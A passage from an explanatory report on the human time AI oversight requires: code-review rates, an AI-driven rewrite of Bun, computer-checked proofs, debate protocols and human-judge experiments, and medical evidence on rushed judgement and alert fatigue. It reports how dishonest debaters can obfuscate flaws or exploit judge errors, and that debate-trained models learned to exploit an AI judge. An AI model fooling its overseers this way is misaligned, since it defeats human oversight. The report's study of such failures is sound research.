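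So 200 lines an hour is a fair planning figure, though it is at the fast end of careful reading. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which borrows its advice from code inspection, gives a usual range of 100 to 200 lines an hour and a limit of two hours per session. It also cites Russell's 1991 measurements. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
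| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 3.7 | about 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | about 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Reviewers found roughly six errors an hour at every speed. Those who read five times as fast therefore found about a fifth as many errors per line, and seem to have missed most of the errors in the code. Another possible explanation is that people slow down when code is bad, in which case slow reviews would find more errors per line because there were more to find.

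*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports a similar contrast within one organisation, where reviews at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of defects and reviews at just over 200 found 68%. Developers did the fast reviews on their own code and colleagues did the slow ones, so the difference can't be attributed to speed alone. Kemerer and Paulk's adjusted result is the main reason to think speed itself matters.

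*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes much further, concluding that coding agents should replace human inspectors. It cites research at Microsoft in which reviews rarely caught deep logic errors, and other work in which most review comments were about style, small improvements and the code's purpose. On this view, the main benefit of review is that colleagues learn about each other's code. But these findings are about review as companies ordinarily practise it, and I would guess that few companies have reviewers read as slowly as 200 lines an hour. The findings are a good reason not to count a quick read as a safeguard, but a weaker reason to give up on slow reviews.

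### Half a million lines in 11 days

Agents now write faster than people can carefully read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and Claude finished the rewrite in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

At 200 lines an hour, reading 535,000 lines takes about 2,675 hours. Someone who could read attentively for five hours a day would need 535 working days, and could read only 2% of the code in the 11 days available. The true reading time would be longer, because 535,000 lines is the length of the old program. Willison (2026) says the change added more than a million lines, which would take over 5,000 hours to read at the same rate. He puts the cost of the AI work at around $165,000 at public prices. Paying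 a reviewer $62 an hour to read 535,000 lines once would cost about the same.

Sumner relied on other checks. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which has about a million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The Rust compiler also rejects several kinds of memory error that had been causing crashes in Bun.

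According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, every change also went through two adversarial reviews meant to find fault with it. Humans can't have done these reviews, because *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's change log, counts about 3,000 changes from 4 to 6 May alone, or roughly one every minute and a half around the clock. After the new version was merged, Claude carried out 11 rounds of security review and the team dealt with what it found. Sumner spent most of his own reading time on the output of these automated processes.

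The new version seems to work well. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June 2026, and Sumner writes that apart from a faster start on Linux "barely anyone noticed". He has an interest in reporting success because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but a badly broken Claude Code would have been hard to hide.

Still, this project was about as easy to check as one of its size can be, because the old program already defined the right behaviour. A new program has no such reference, and tests work best for behaviour that somebody thought to test. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who tested AI-written changes on a staging copy of the system before release. This worked well for anything the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automatic recovery, where the only evidence came from other software.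 If a project like this has a few hours of human reading available, they should probably go to those less visible parts.

### The shortcuts developers take

Most everyday code review involves reading some of the code but not all of it. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* sometimes read every line, particularly when adding to an existing product. More often they saved time by skimming or, as described earlier, by trusting the agent's plan or its test results. One looked over the names of the new functions and the agent's summary of its changes. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when their results agreed.

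They also trusted the agent more where they knew less. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature written in it and said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That would count as a full review on a timesheet, despite the developer's inexperience with Go.

The developers complained that when an agent fixes one fault it may change other parts of the code, so they feel they have to review everything again. Work that goes back twice therefore needs three readings. They also find an agent's code slower to read than their own. Kemerer and Paulk's developers were reviewing their own programs, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast for code that an agent wrote. The interviews date from mid-2025 and were mostly with people at one company who gave their agents fairly small tasks. Larger tasks would make both problems worse.

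The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests how often such shortcuts miss defects. Each of the 36 participants built six short Python functions with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions had warned that those tests covered only the basics. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

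They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects they found, so five more minutes on the other tasks would not necessarily have been enough. What they checked seems to have mattered at least as much as how long they spent.

One function added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example in the instructions could miss this defect, and so could a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Participants went beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they had the evidence on screen but didn't realise what it meant.

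After three tasks the participants saw their results, and in the second half they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They checked no more often than before, but they chose better what to check. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third failed openly, so participants also had far more reason to be suspicious than they would at work. Their confidence barely changed, so asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor way to find out whether they had enough time.

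### When a computer can check the work

In mathematics, reviewers can avoid reading a proof by having it verified in Lean. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, was 17 million lines long. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take 85,000 hours, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

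They could do this because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter who wrote the proof or how clumsy or long it is.

People still have to check that the final theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, except a well-understood set, lie on one line. Stating this in Lean takes a few lines, plus the definitions they depend on. Someone also has to check that the proof uses no extra assumptions, and everyone has to trust the checking program, so several independent checks were worth running.

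None of this takes longer when the proof is longer. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed by computer a later version of only 76,000 lines. The shorter version, which would take about 380 hours to read, helps anyone who wants to understand the argument, but it doesn't reduce the work for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

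A task allows this if someone can write down exactly what counts as correct, in a form that a computer can check and that is much shorter than the work itself. Many programs qualify at least in part. A sorting routine must return the same items in the right order, and a compressed file must unpack to the original. The Bun tests are only a partial specification, because they cover many examples rather than every possible input.

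The main risk is then a mistake in the description. If the description of the sorting routine requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Reviewers should therefore spend their time checking the description carefully, because if it is wrong, even a flawless proof doesn't show that the program does what was intended.

A computer can't fully check most of the work in GDPval. The graders cared about relevance, structure and style as well as accuracy, and nobody knows how to define those precisely enough for a computer. The same is true of what makes a book summary good, or whether an agent did what its user meant. For work like this, a planner can have a computer check what it can, such as the arithmetic in a financial report, and set aside human time for the rest. Debate between AI systems aims to shorten the human review by having a person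 check one disputed step instead of the whole work.

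## Judging debates between AI systems

The judge of a debate between two AI systems knows less about the question than either of them. Each debater is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case. Irving and colleagues shorten the judge's work by requiring a debater to show only that one of its opponent's arguments is wrong, so the judge can ignore the others. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks if they leave an argument unanswered.

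*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large code change. One AI writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the writer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere). The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

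Checking the reviewing AI's objection to a code change might take a judge a minute. If the change had 2,000 lines, reading all of it at 200 lines an hour would take ten hours. But a judge who checks only the objection never looks at most of the code, and relies on the reviewing AI to have raised any other problems.

### A fixed number of judgements

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the work. The simplest version has three steps:

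1. One debater, Alice, does the task and writes out every step.
2. The other debater, Bob, reads all of it and either accepts it or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks the step that Bob named and nothing else.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and an honest Bob can name it. If all her steps are right, any step Bob names will pass the judge's check. The judge checks only the step Bob names, so a thousand-page contract takes no more of the judge's work than a ten-page one. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the task takes, and wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

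The proof assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole written-out argument. It also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how people would answer any question that comes up, and that the judge answers correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgements on which people disagree. In their example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because its method is flawed. Alice predicts that three quarters of raters would call the study flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

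The number of judgements is still constant, but planners shouldn't assume that this makes it practical. Even for a task that isn't very sensitive to small changes in the raters' opinions, the published protocol has to measure the share of raters who give a particular answer to within one part in 600. By its formula, this takes about 20 million judgements of a single step, and a task ten times as sensitive would need a hundred times as many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked proof with different constants, which they trust more. Nobody would run the protocol with these numbers, and an ordinary survey that tolerates an error of five percentage points needs only about 300 raters, but the proof would no longer apply.

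### How a judge can check a million steps with 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read in bits, each a 0 or 1. It treats the work as a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is.

Suppose a network of three gates takes the input bits 1, 0, 1 and 1. The correct output is 1, but Alice wants the judge to believe it is 0.

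| Gate | Inputs | Correct value | Value Alice writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate 1 (AND) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate 2 (AND) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate 3 (OR), the output | gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

Bob names gate 2. The judge reads Alice's value for it, which is 0, and its two inputs, which are both 1. An AND gate with those inputs gives 1, so Alice loses. If she had written the correct value for gate 2, she would have had to lie about gate 3 instead, because its inputs would have been 0 and 1. A wrong output always leaves at least one gate whose value doesn't match its inputs.

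The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂(*s*) bits because that is how many it takes to name one of *s* gates. Then the judge reads one bit for Alice's value and two for the inputs:

*bits read = log₂(number of gates) + 3*

The judge therefore needs to read 20 + 3 = 23 bits for a computation with 2²⁰ gates (about a million), and 43 bits for one with 2⁴⁰ gates (about a trillion). Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

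The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. The debaters do much more work than the judge, because Alice writes out all million gate values and Bob has to check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, and list as an open problem whether debates between real language models would need so few checks.

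### From bits to minutes

A person can read 23 digits in well under a minute, but bits are a poor measure of human work. The judge's last task in the proof is to look up what an AND or OR gate does, while in the caffeine example it is to decide whether a study's method is sound, which could take an expert hours. The judge in the proof also knows the network's layout beforehand, whereas a real judge has to learn enough about the work to understand the disputed step.

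The sample company's team could review 11 of the GDPval deliverables in its 20 hours a day. If debates reduced each review to a ten-minute question, the team could judge 120 a day. If each question took three hours, the team could judge only six, and would do better to review the deliverables without a debate.

The work also has to break into steps that someone can judge separately. That is plausible for a calculation and much of a contract, but harder for the book summaries in the previous section, where a fault might show up only across several chapters. Alice could include a step such as "these remarks together show growing resentment", but the judge would then have to read all the remarks, and the check would no longer be short.

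A judge's mistakes can matter more in a debate than in ordinary review, because the debaters influence which question the judge has to answer. Suppose all of Alice's million steps are right, but one in 10,000 looks odd enough that a judge would wrongly reject it. A dishonest Bob can then win by challenging any one of those 100 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to extend their proof to judges who are reliably wrong about some questions.

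### When neither side can find the flaw

An honest Bob also has to be able to find the wrong step. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't identify its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

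Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, which nobody can do efficiently. Some widely used encryption relies on this for its security. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* mentions that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

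*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Giving the judge more time doesn't solve this, because neither debater can tell the judge where to look. The judge could work through every step, but debate is meant to avoid that. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the problem as an area of active research.

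Prover-estimator debate is a partial solution. Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, and no longer has to identify the false one. Alice then has to pick a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a single question is left for a person to answer. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimates were.

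If one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way inside that claim, his next estimate will be off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that neither debater can find.

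The disadvantage is that Bob can defeat some true arguments by assigning low probabilities to many of their claims. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't cause a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. Even if up to a sixth of all the studies were badly flawed, a majority would still support the drug.

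If Alice can't find a stable way to argue for a correct answer, the protocol rejects it. This is safer than accepting a wrong answer, but someone then has to review the work another way or do without it, and a time budget should allow for this. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims he has to consider at once, so Alice can split an argument into only a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version of the work corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly.

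### The first experiments with human judges

Early experiments gave the judges very little time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked 194 online workers to choose between two answers to a question about a long text, usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. The workers had 90 seconds to look at the text, an argument for each answer, and supporting quotations. Human writers wrote the arguments, half of which defended a wrong answer.

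Workers were most accurate when they saw the text and the quotations without the arguments. With the arguments, they took a median of 57 seconds, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. In pilot rounds, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. But even two minutes is far too short to read 5,000 words, so these results don't show what people could do with enough time. The arguments also didn't respond to each other.

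Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a counter-argument to each side and raised the limit to five minutes per judgement. They chose this limit by timing the better judges in a pilot, who took a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments, 56 on the counter-arguments and 117 once they could see the text. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, those who read both rounds of arguments were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those who saw only the text and quotations. The difference could be due to chance.

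Debate did better when the judges couldn't see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them student debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges knew only what the debaters told them, plus short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. They picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of cases with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

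Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 against 4.0 for the single adviser. Sessions of both kinds averaged about 1,000 words. At 200 words a minute, a judge could read a session of that length in five minutes, while the whole story would take about 25. The true saving was smaller, because judges also had to think, write questions and wait for replies.

Judges decided when to stop the debate. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect a score of about −0.47 by stopping. Becoming certain would raise that to zero before the penalty, which would justify up to nine more rounds, so the penalty was quite mild for judges with real doubts.

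Judges stopped too early in 33% of the debates they got wrong. In 25% they decided after only one round, and in 8% they decided right after changing their minds, before either debater could respond. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. A round averaged about 1,300 characters, so this would add little more than a minute of reading.

More judging time would not have prevented every mistake. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to make good use of the evidence. In 38% (the categories overlap), the judge overlooked a clear argument, which a slower reading might have prevented.

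### Debates between AI systems

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% with a single AI adviser. The AI debaters quoted less useful evidence than human debaters did and often repeated themselves.

A year later, debates between AI systems did help human judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a newer version of GPT-4 and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Letting the judges ask questions during the debate didn't raise their accuracy, so a planner could probably save time by leaving out that step.

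The judges made 6,476 judgements, including those in single-adviser sessions, in just over a thousand hours, or about nine minutes each. This is probably the best available figure for how long it takes to judge a debate, though the transcripts were about short stories and no more than 900 words long. At nine minutes each, the sample company's team could judge about 130 debates a day.

Judges were also fairly good at recognising when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. A company could accept those verdicts and have someone read the full story for the other 35%. Each question would then take about 18 minutes on average, with nine for the debate and nearly nine for the extra reading. Reading every story takes 25 minutes per question, so this approach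 would save about seven minutes, compared with 16 for relying on debate alone.

More recent experiments have used material other than short stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess factual claims. In both groups, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and those with mainstream views benefited more.

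Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

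A useless debate could have produced almost nine points of that rise, because people who abandoned their beliefs and guessed between the two answers would be right 50% of the time. The final accuracy of 57.6% isn't far above guessing, and few overseers could rely on it. Combining the verdicts of several judges, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but each decision then takes several people's time. When judges also discussed the debate with each other for three to ten minutes, their accuracy didn't improve any further.

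| Experiment | Who argued | Time or reading per judgement | Right after debate | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | People | Up to 90 seconds | No improvement | Text and quotations |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with text and quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 1,000 words | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
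| Khan and colleagues | AI | About 9 minutes | 88% | 78% with one adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | Up to 600 words | 58% | 49% with one adviser |

The experiments in the table compared debate with different alternatives, so their results don't show that debate works once judges get more than five minutes. The experiments that found no benefit compared debate with giving people the text and useful quotations. Those that found a benefit compared it with an adviser who was wrong half the time and had nobody to contradict them. Few companies would choose such an adviser, so that comparison makes debate look good. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one study in which the strongest alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where the judge hears from two advisers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from simply hearing both sides, which takes less reading than several rounds of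 rebuttal.

### Whether one objection is enough

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but with AI models instead of people as judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was right. Unlike in most earlier experiments, no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so the comparison with a single adviser was fairer.

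Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. One judge did its own checking in at least two thirds of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in less than a third with one. Human overseers might react the same way, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

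The result seems to conflict with Michael and colleagues' finding that judges made mistakes by stopping after one round. A likely explanation is that Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole problem and solution, so they could test an objection themselves. Michael and colleagues' judges couldn't read the story and needed the other debater to expose a misleading quotation. One good critique may be enough for an overseer who can see the work and has time to check the disputed part. An overseer who depends on the debaters for evidence should probably wait for a reply.

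### Human time in training and in use

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, people judge debates only while the models are in training. Once a company uses the system, the debate continues without human feedback, and the company trusts Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't point out a flaw. Ordinary outputs take no overseer time because nobody looks at them, so safety depends on how well training worked. It would be misleading to say that "humans judge the debates" when describing the system in use.

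The training itself could take a lot of human time. OpenAI's book-summary project used about 100,000 comparisons and sample summaries. Judging that many debates at nine minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to use AI judges, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018.

Evidence on whether this works is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the three small open models they tested improved significantly. The researchers also cite two 2026 studies that used debate in training. In one, models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit weaknesses in the AI judge. In the other, debate training made models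 less likely to chase rewards in unintended ways than a standard method that also used AI feedback did. Having people judge a random sample of the training debates would help show whether the debaters had learned to fool the AI judge, and would take far less time than judging them all.

A company can also keep people involved after training by escalating every output Bob objects to. If Bob objected to 2% of the sample company's 6,000 daily actions, its reviewers would have 120 debates to judge, which at nine minutes each would take 18 of the team's 20 hours. An objection rate of 3% would take 27 hours, so the company would have to measure how often Bob objects before it could promise that a person will judge every dispute.

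## What clinicians miss when they are rushed

A company that can't spare nine minutes per debate, or three minutes per action, can ask its reviewers to work faster. Little research measures how this affects AI oversight. Medicine offers better evidence, because doctors judge one case after another, often in a hurry, and researchers can compare their verdicts with a known answer.

The usual time per case varies widely. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* cites averages of 35 and 76 seconds for reading a mammogram in Britain's breast screening programme. In a British lung cancer screening trial, four radiologists averaged between 7 and 12.4 minutes per CT scan when they read alone, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*. None of these times applies directly to reviewing an AI agent's work,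 though the relation between lost time and extra errors may apply better.

### Reading scans at double speed

In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), lead researcher Evgeniya Sokolovskaya discusses the most direct experiment on reading speed, a pilot study of five radiologists. The researchers first timed the radiologists at their normal pace. Each radiologist then read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at that pace and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made six major misses in 60 scans at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%). Four of the five missed more when they hurried.

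Suppose a radiologist working at a normal pace reads 40 scans in ten hours and makes four major misses, but at double the pace reads 80 scans and makes about 21. Whether the faster pace is worse depends on what would otherwise happen to the extra 40 scans. Hurrying might find more disease overall if nobody would ever read them otherwise, but it only adds misses if they could wait until the next day.

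Five radiologists are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals with a more typical mix of cases. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a similar criticism by Muroff and Berlin, who accept such small samples in a pilot but not as a basis for rules about all radiologists. The experiment also made the radiologists read faster than they normally do, so it doesn't show that naturally fast readers are careless.

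According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists may be able to read a plain X-ray quickly with little loss of accuracy, but speed commonly reduces accuracy on CT scans, which contain many images. Reviewing an agent's 60-step log is probably more like reading a CT scan, and reviewing its request to run the tests is probably more like reading an X-ray.

Ordinary work records can hide the effect of speed. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study in which errors were associated with busier shifts but also with longer reading times. Slow reading is unlikely to have caused the errors, since hard scans take longer and are easier to get wrong. A company that compared its reviewers' times with their mistakes could see the same pattern and wrongly conclude that it was safe to speed everyone up.

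### Diagnosis against the clock

Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016), in *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, gave eight written cases to residents (doctors training in a specialty) at three Saudi hospitals. After each case, 23 of the residents saw a progress message, which increasingly showed them as behind schedule. The messages were false, and nobody had a real time limit. These residents averaged 96 seconds per case, while the 19 who saw no messages averaged 152. The rushed group scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy and the other group 0.51, so the rushed residents made 37% more errors.

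At those speeds, a rushed resident would get through about 37 cases an hour and an unhurried one about 24. Both would score the equivalent of about 12 correct diagnoses, but the rushed resident would also make 25 wrong ones instead of 12. In Russell's measurements of code review, reviewers similarly found roughly six errors per hour at any reading speed.

That pattern didn't hold in a follow-up, *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*. Rushed participants spent 86 seconds per case, compared with 182 for the others, and their accuracy was 0.44 compared with 0.53. At those rates, they would have made more correct diagnoses per hour. They also reported more stress and thought of fewer plausible alternative diagnoses. A rushed reviewer may likewise settle on the first explanation of what an AI agent is doing.

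Other experiments found no loss of accuracy. Alqahtani describes one by Norman and colleagues in which residents diagnosed 20 cases, some told to be quick and others to be careful. The quick group took about 30% less time and was just as accurate. A similar experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, which *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* also covers, tested 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors and again found no significant difference in accuracy between the fast and slow conditions.

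| Experiment | Cut in time per case | Errors at the slower pace | Errors when rushed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokolovskaya and colleagues, CT scans | 50% | 10% | 27% |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, written cases | 37% | 49% | 67% |
| Follow-up with written cases | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Norman and colleagues, written cases | about 30% | about 55% | about 55% |

Alqahtani and colleagues suggest that rushing does harm when a case is moderately difficult and the doctor has moderate experience. They found no significant effect on their four hardest cases, or among the more experienced half of their 42 residents. But splitting the residents into smaller groups makes any real effect harder to detect. The result for the hardest cases (*p* = 0.08) is weak evidence of an effect, not good evidence that there is none.

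Another of the team's experiments applied too little time pressure to show whether pressure affects accuracy. ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance*, found almost identical accuracy with and without pressure, but the pressured group was only 12 seconds faster. The experiment does show that extra time can't make up for missing knowledge. Participants spent nearly twice as long on complex cases as on simple ones and still got most of the complex ones wrong. Only one of the 37 recognised septic shock caused by pneumonia.

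Time pressure seems to matter more when people have to look something up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a medical search tool, under one of three levels of time pressure. Searching raised accuracy by 29 percentage points under low pressure but by only 10 under high pressure. An overseer who has to open a file to see what an agent is about to send is in a similar position, and may not open it when under pressure.

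The two experiments that cut time by about half are the most useful for planning. Errors rose by a factor of 1.2 in one and 2.7 in the other. The larger factor is the safer assumption for reviewers who normally catch most faults, since people who are already wrong half the time have less room to get worse. If the sample company's reviewers caught 90% of dangerous actions at three minutes each, they might catch between 73% and 88% at 90 seconds. We can't estimate from these experiments how many they would catch at 12 seconds, a fifteenth of the original time.

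### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, but doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In the paper's own data, 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. They typically accepted about a fifth of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. In a year, the median clinician received nearly 1,000 drug alerts and more than 4,000 reminders.

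High override rates could come from tired doctors or from bad alerts. Suppose 20 of a doctor's 1,000 alerts in a year deserve action. A doctor who reads every alert and acts on exactly those 20 overrides 98% of the alerts. A doctor who accepts 20 at random also overrides 98%, but will probably act on none of the important ones, or perhaps one. To tell the two apart, someone has to check which of the dismissed alerts were right. The high approval rates that people often take as proof of approval fatigue need a similar check.

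Clinicians probably learned nothing new from many of the alerts in New York. Nearly a third of drug alerts and a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Overriding a repeat is often sensible, for instance when a patient has taken two drugs together for months without trouble and the same alert appears at each renewal.

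Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw in a year made no measurable difference. Responses to new reminders generally didn't wear off over the following months, although the researchers could follow only six such reminders. This suggests that clinicians react more to how many alerts they get and how useful those are than to how long they have been getting them.

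The study by Ancker and colleagues doesn't show that hurry is harmless. It had no information about time pressure during a visit, and a doctor with few patients a year may still be rushed on a given afternoon. It also didn't assess whether individual overrides were appropriate. Another study it cites did so for alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, and the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts displayed at the same time. Useless alerts can therefore lead people to miss useful ones, even if most overrides are justified.

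Clinicians also dismiss alerts that come at the wrong time. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a request to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was "not a priority" at that moment. More staff would do little about such alerts. Removing bad alerts can help, but when a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

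### A working day of 27 hours

Following clinical guidelines also takes more time than doctors have. A committee that recommends ten minutes of advice for a group of patients rarely calculates how many doctors that would occupy. Johansson, Guyatt and Montori (2023), in *Guidelines should consider clinicians’ time needed to treat*, argue that committees should calculate this before they recommend anything. They point out that Norway would need more general practitioners than it has just to follow the European guidelines on high blood pressure.

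Their measure, *time needed to treat*, is the clinician time it takes to improve the outcome for one person, as MDedge explains. If advice takes ten minutes and helps one patient in 50, the time needed to treat is 500 minutes. A second calculation shows whether a health service can afford the advice. Johansson described it to the Swedish news site Akademiliv (2023):

*Share of available time = time per intervention × eligible patients ÷ clinician time available*

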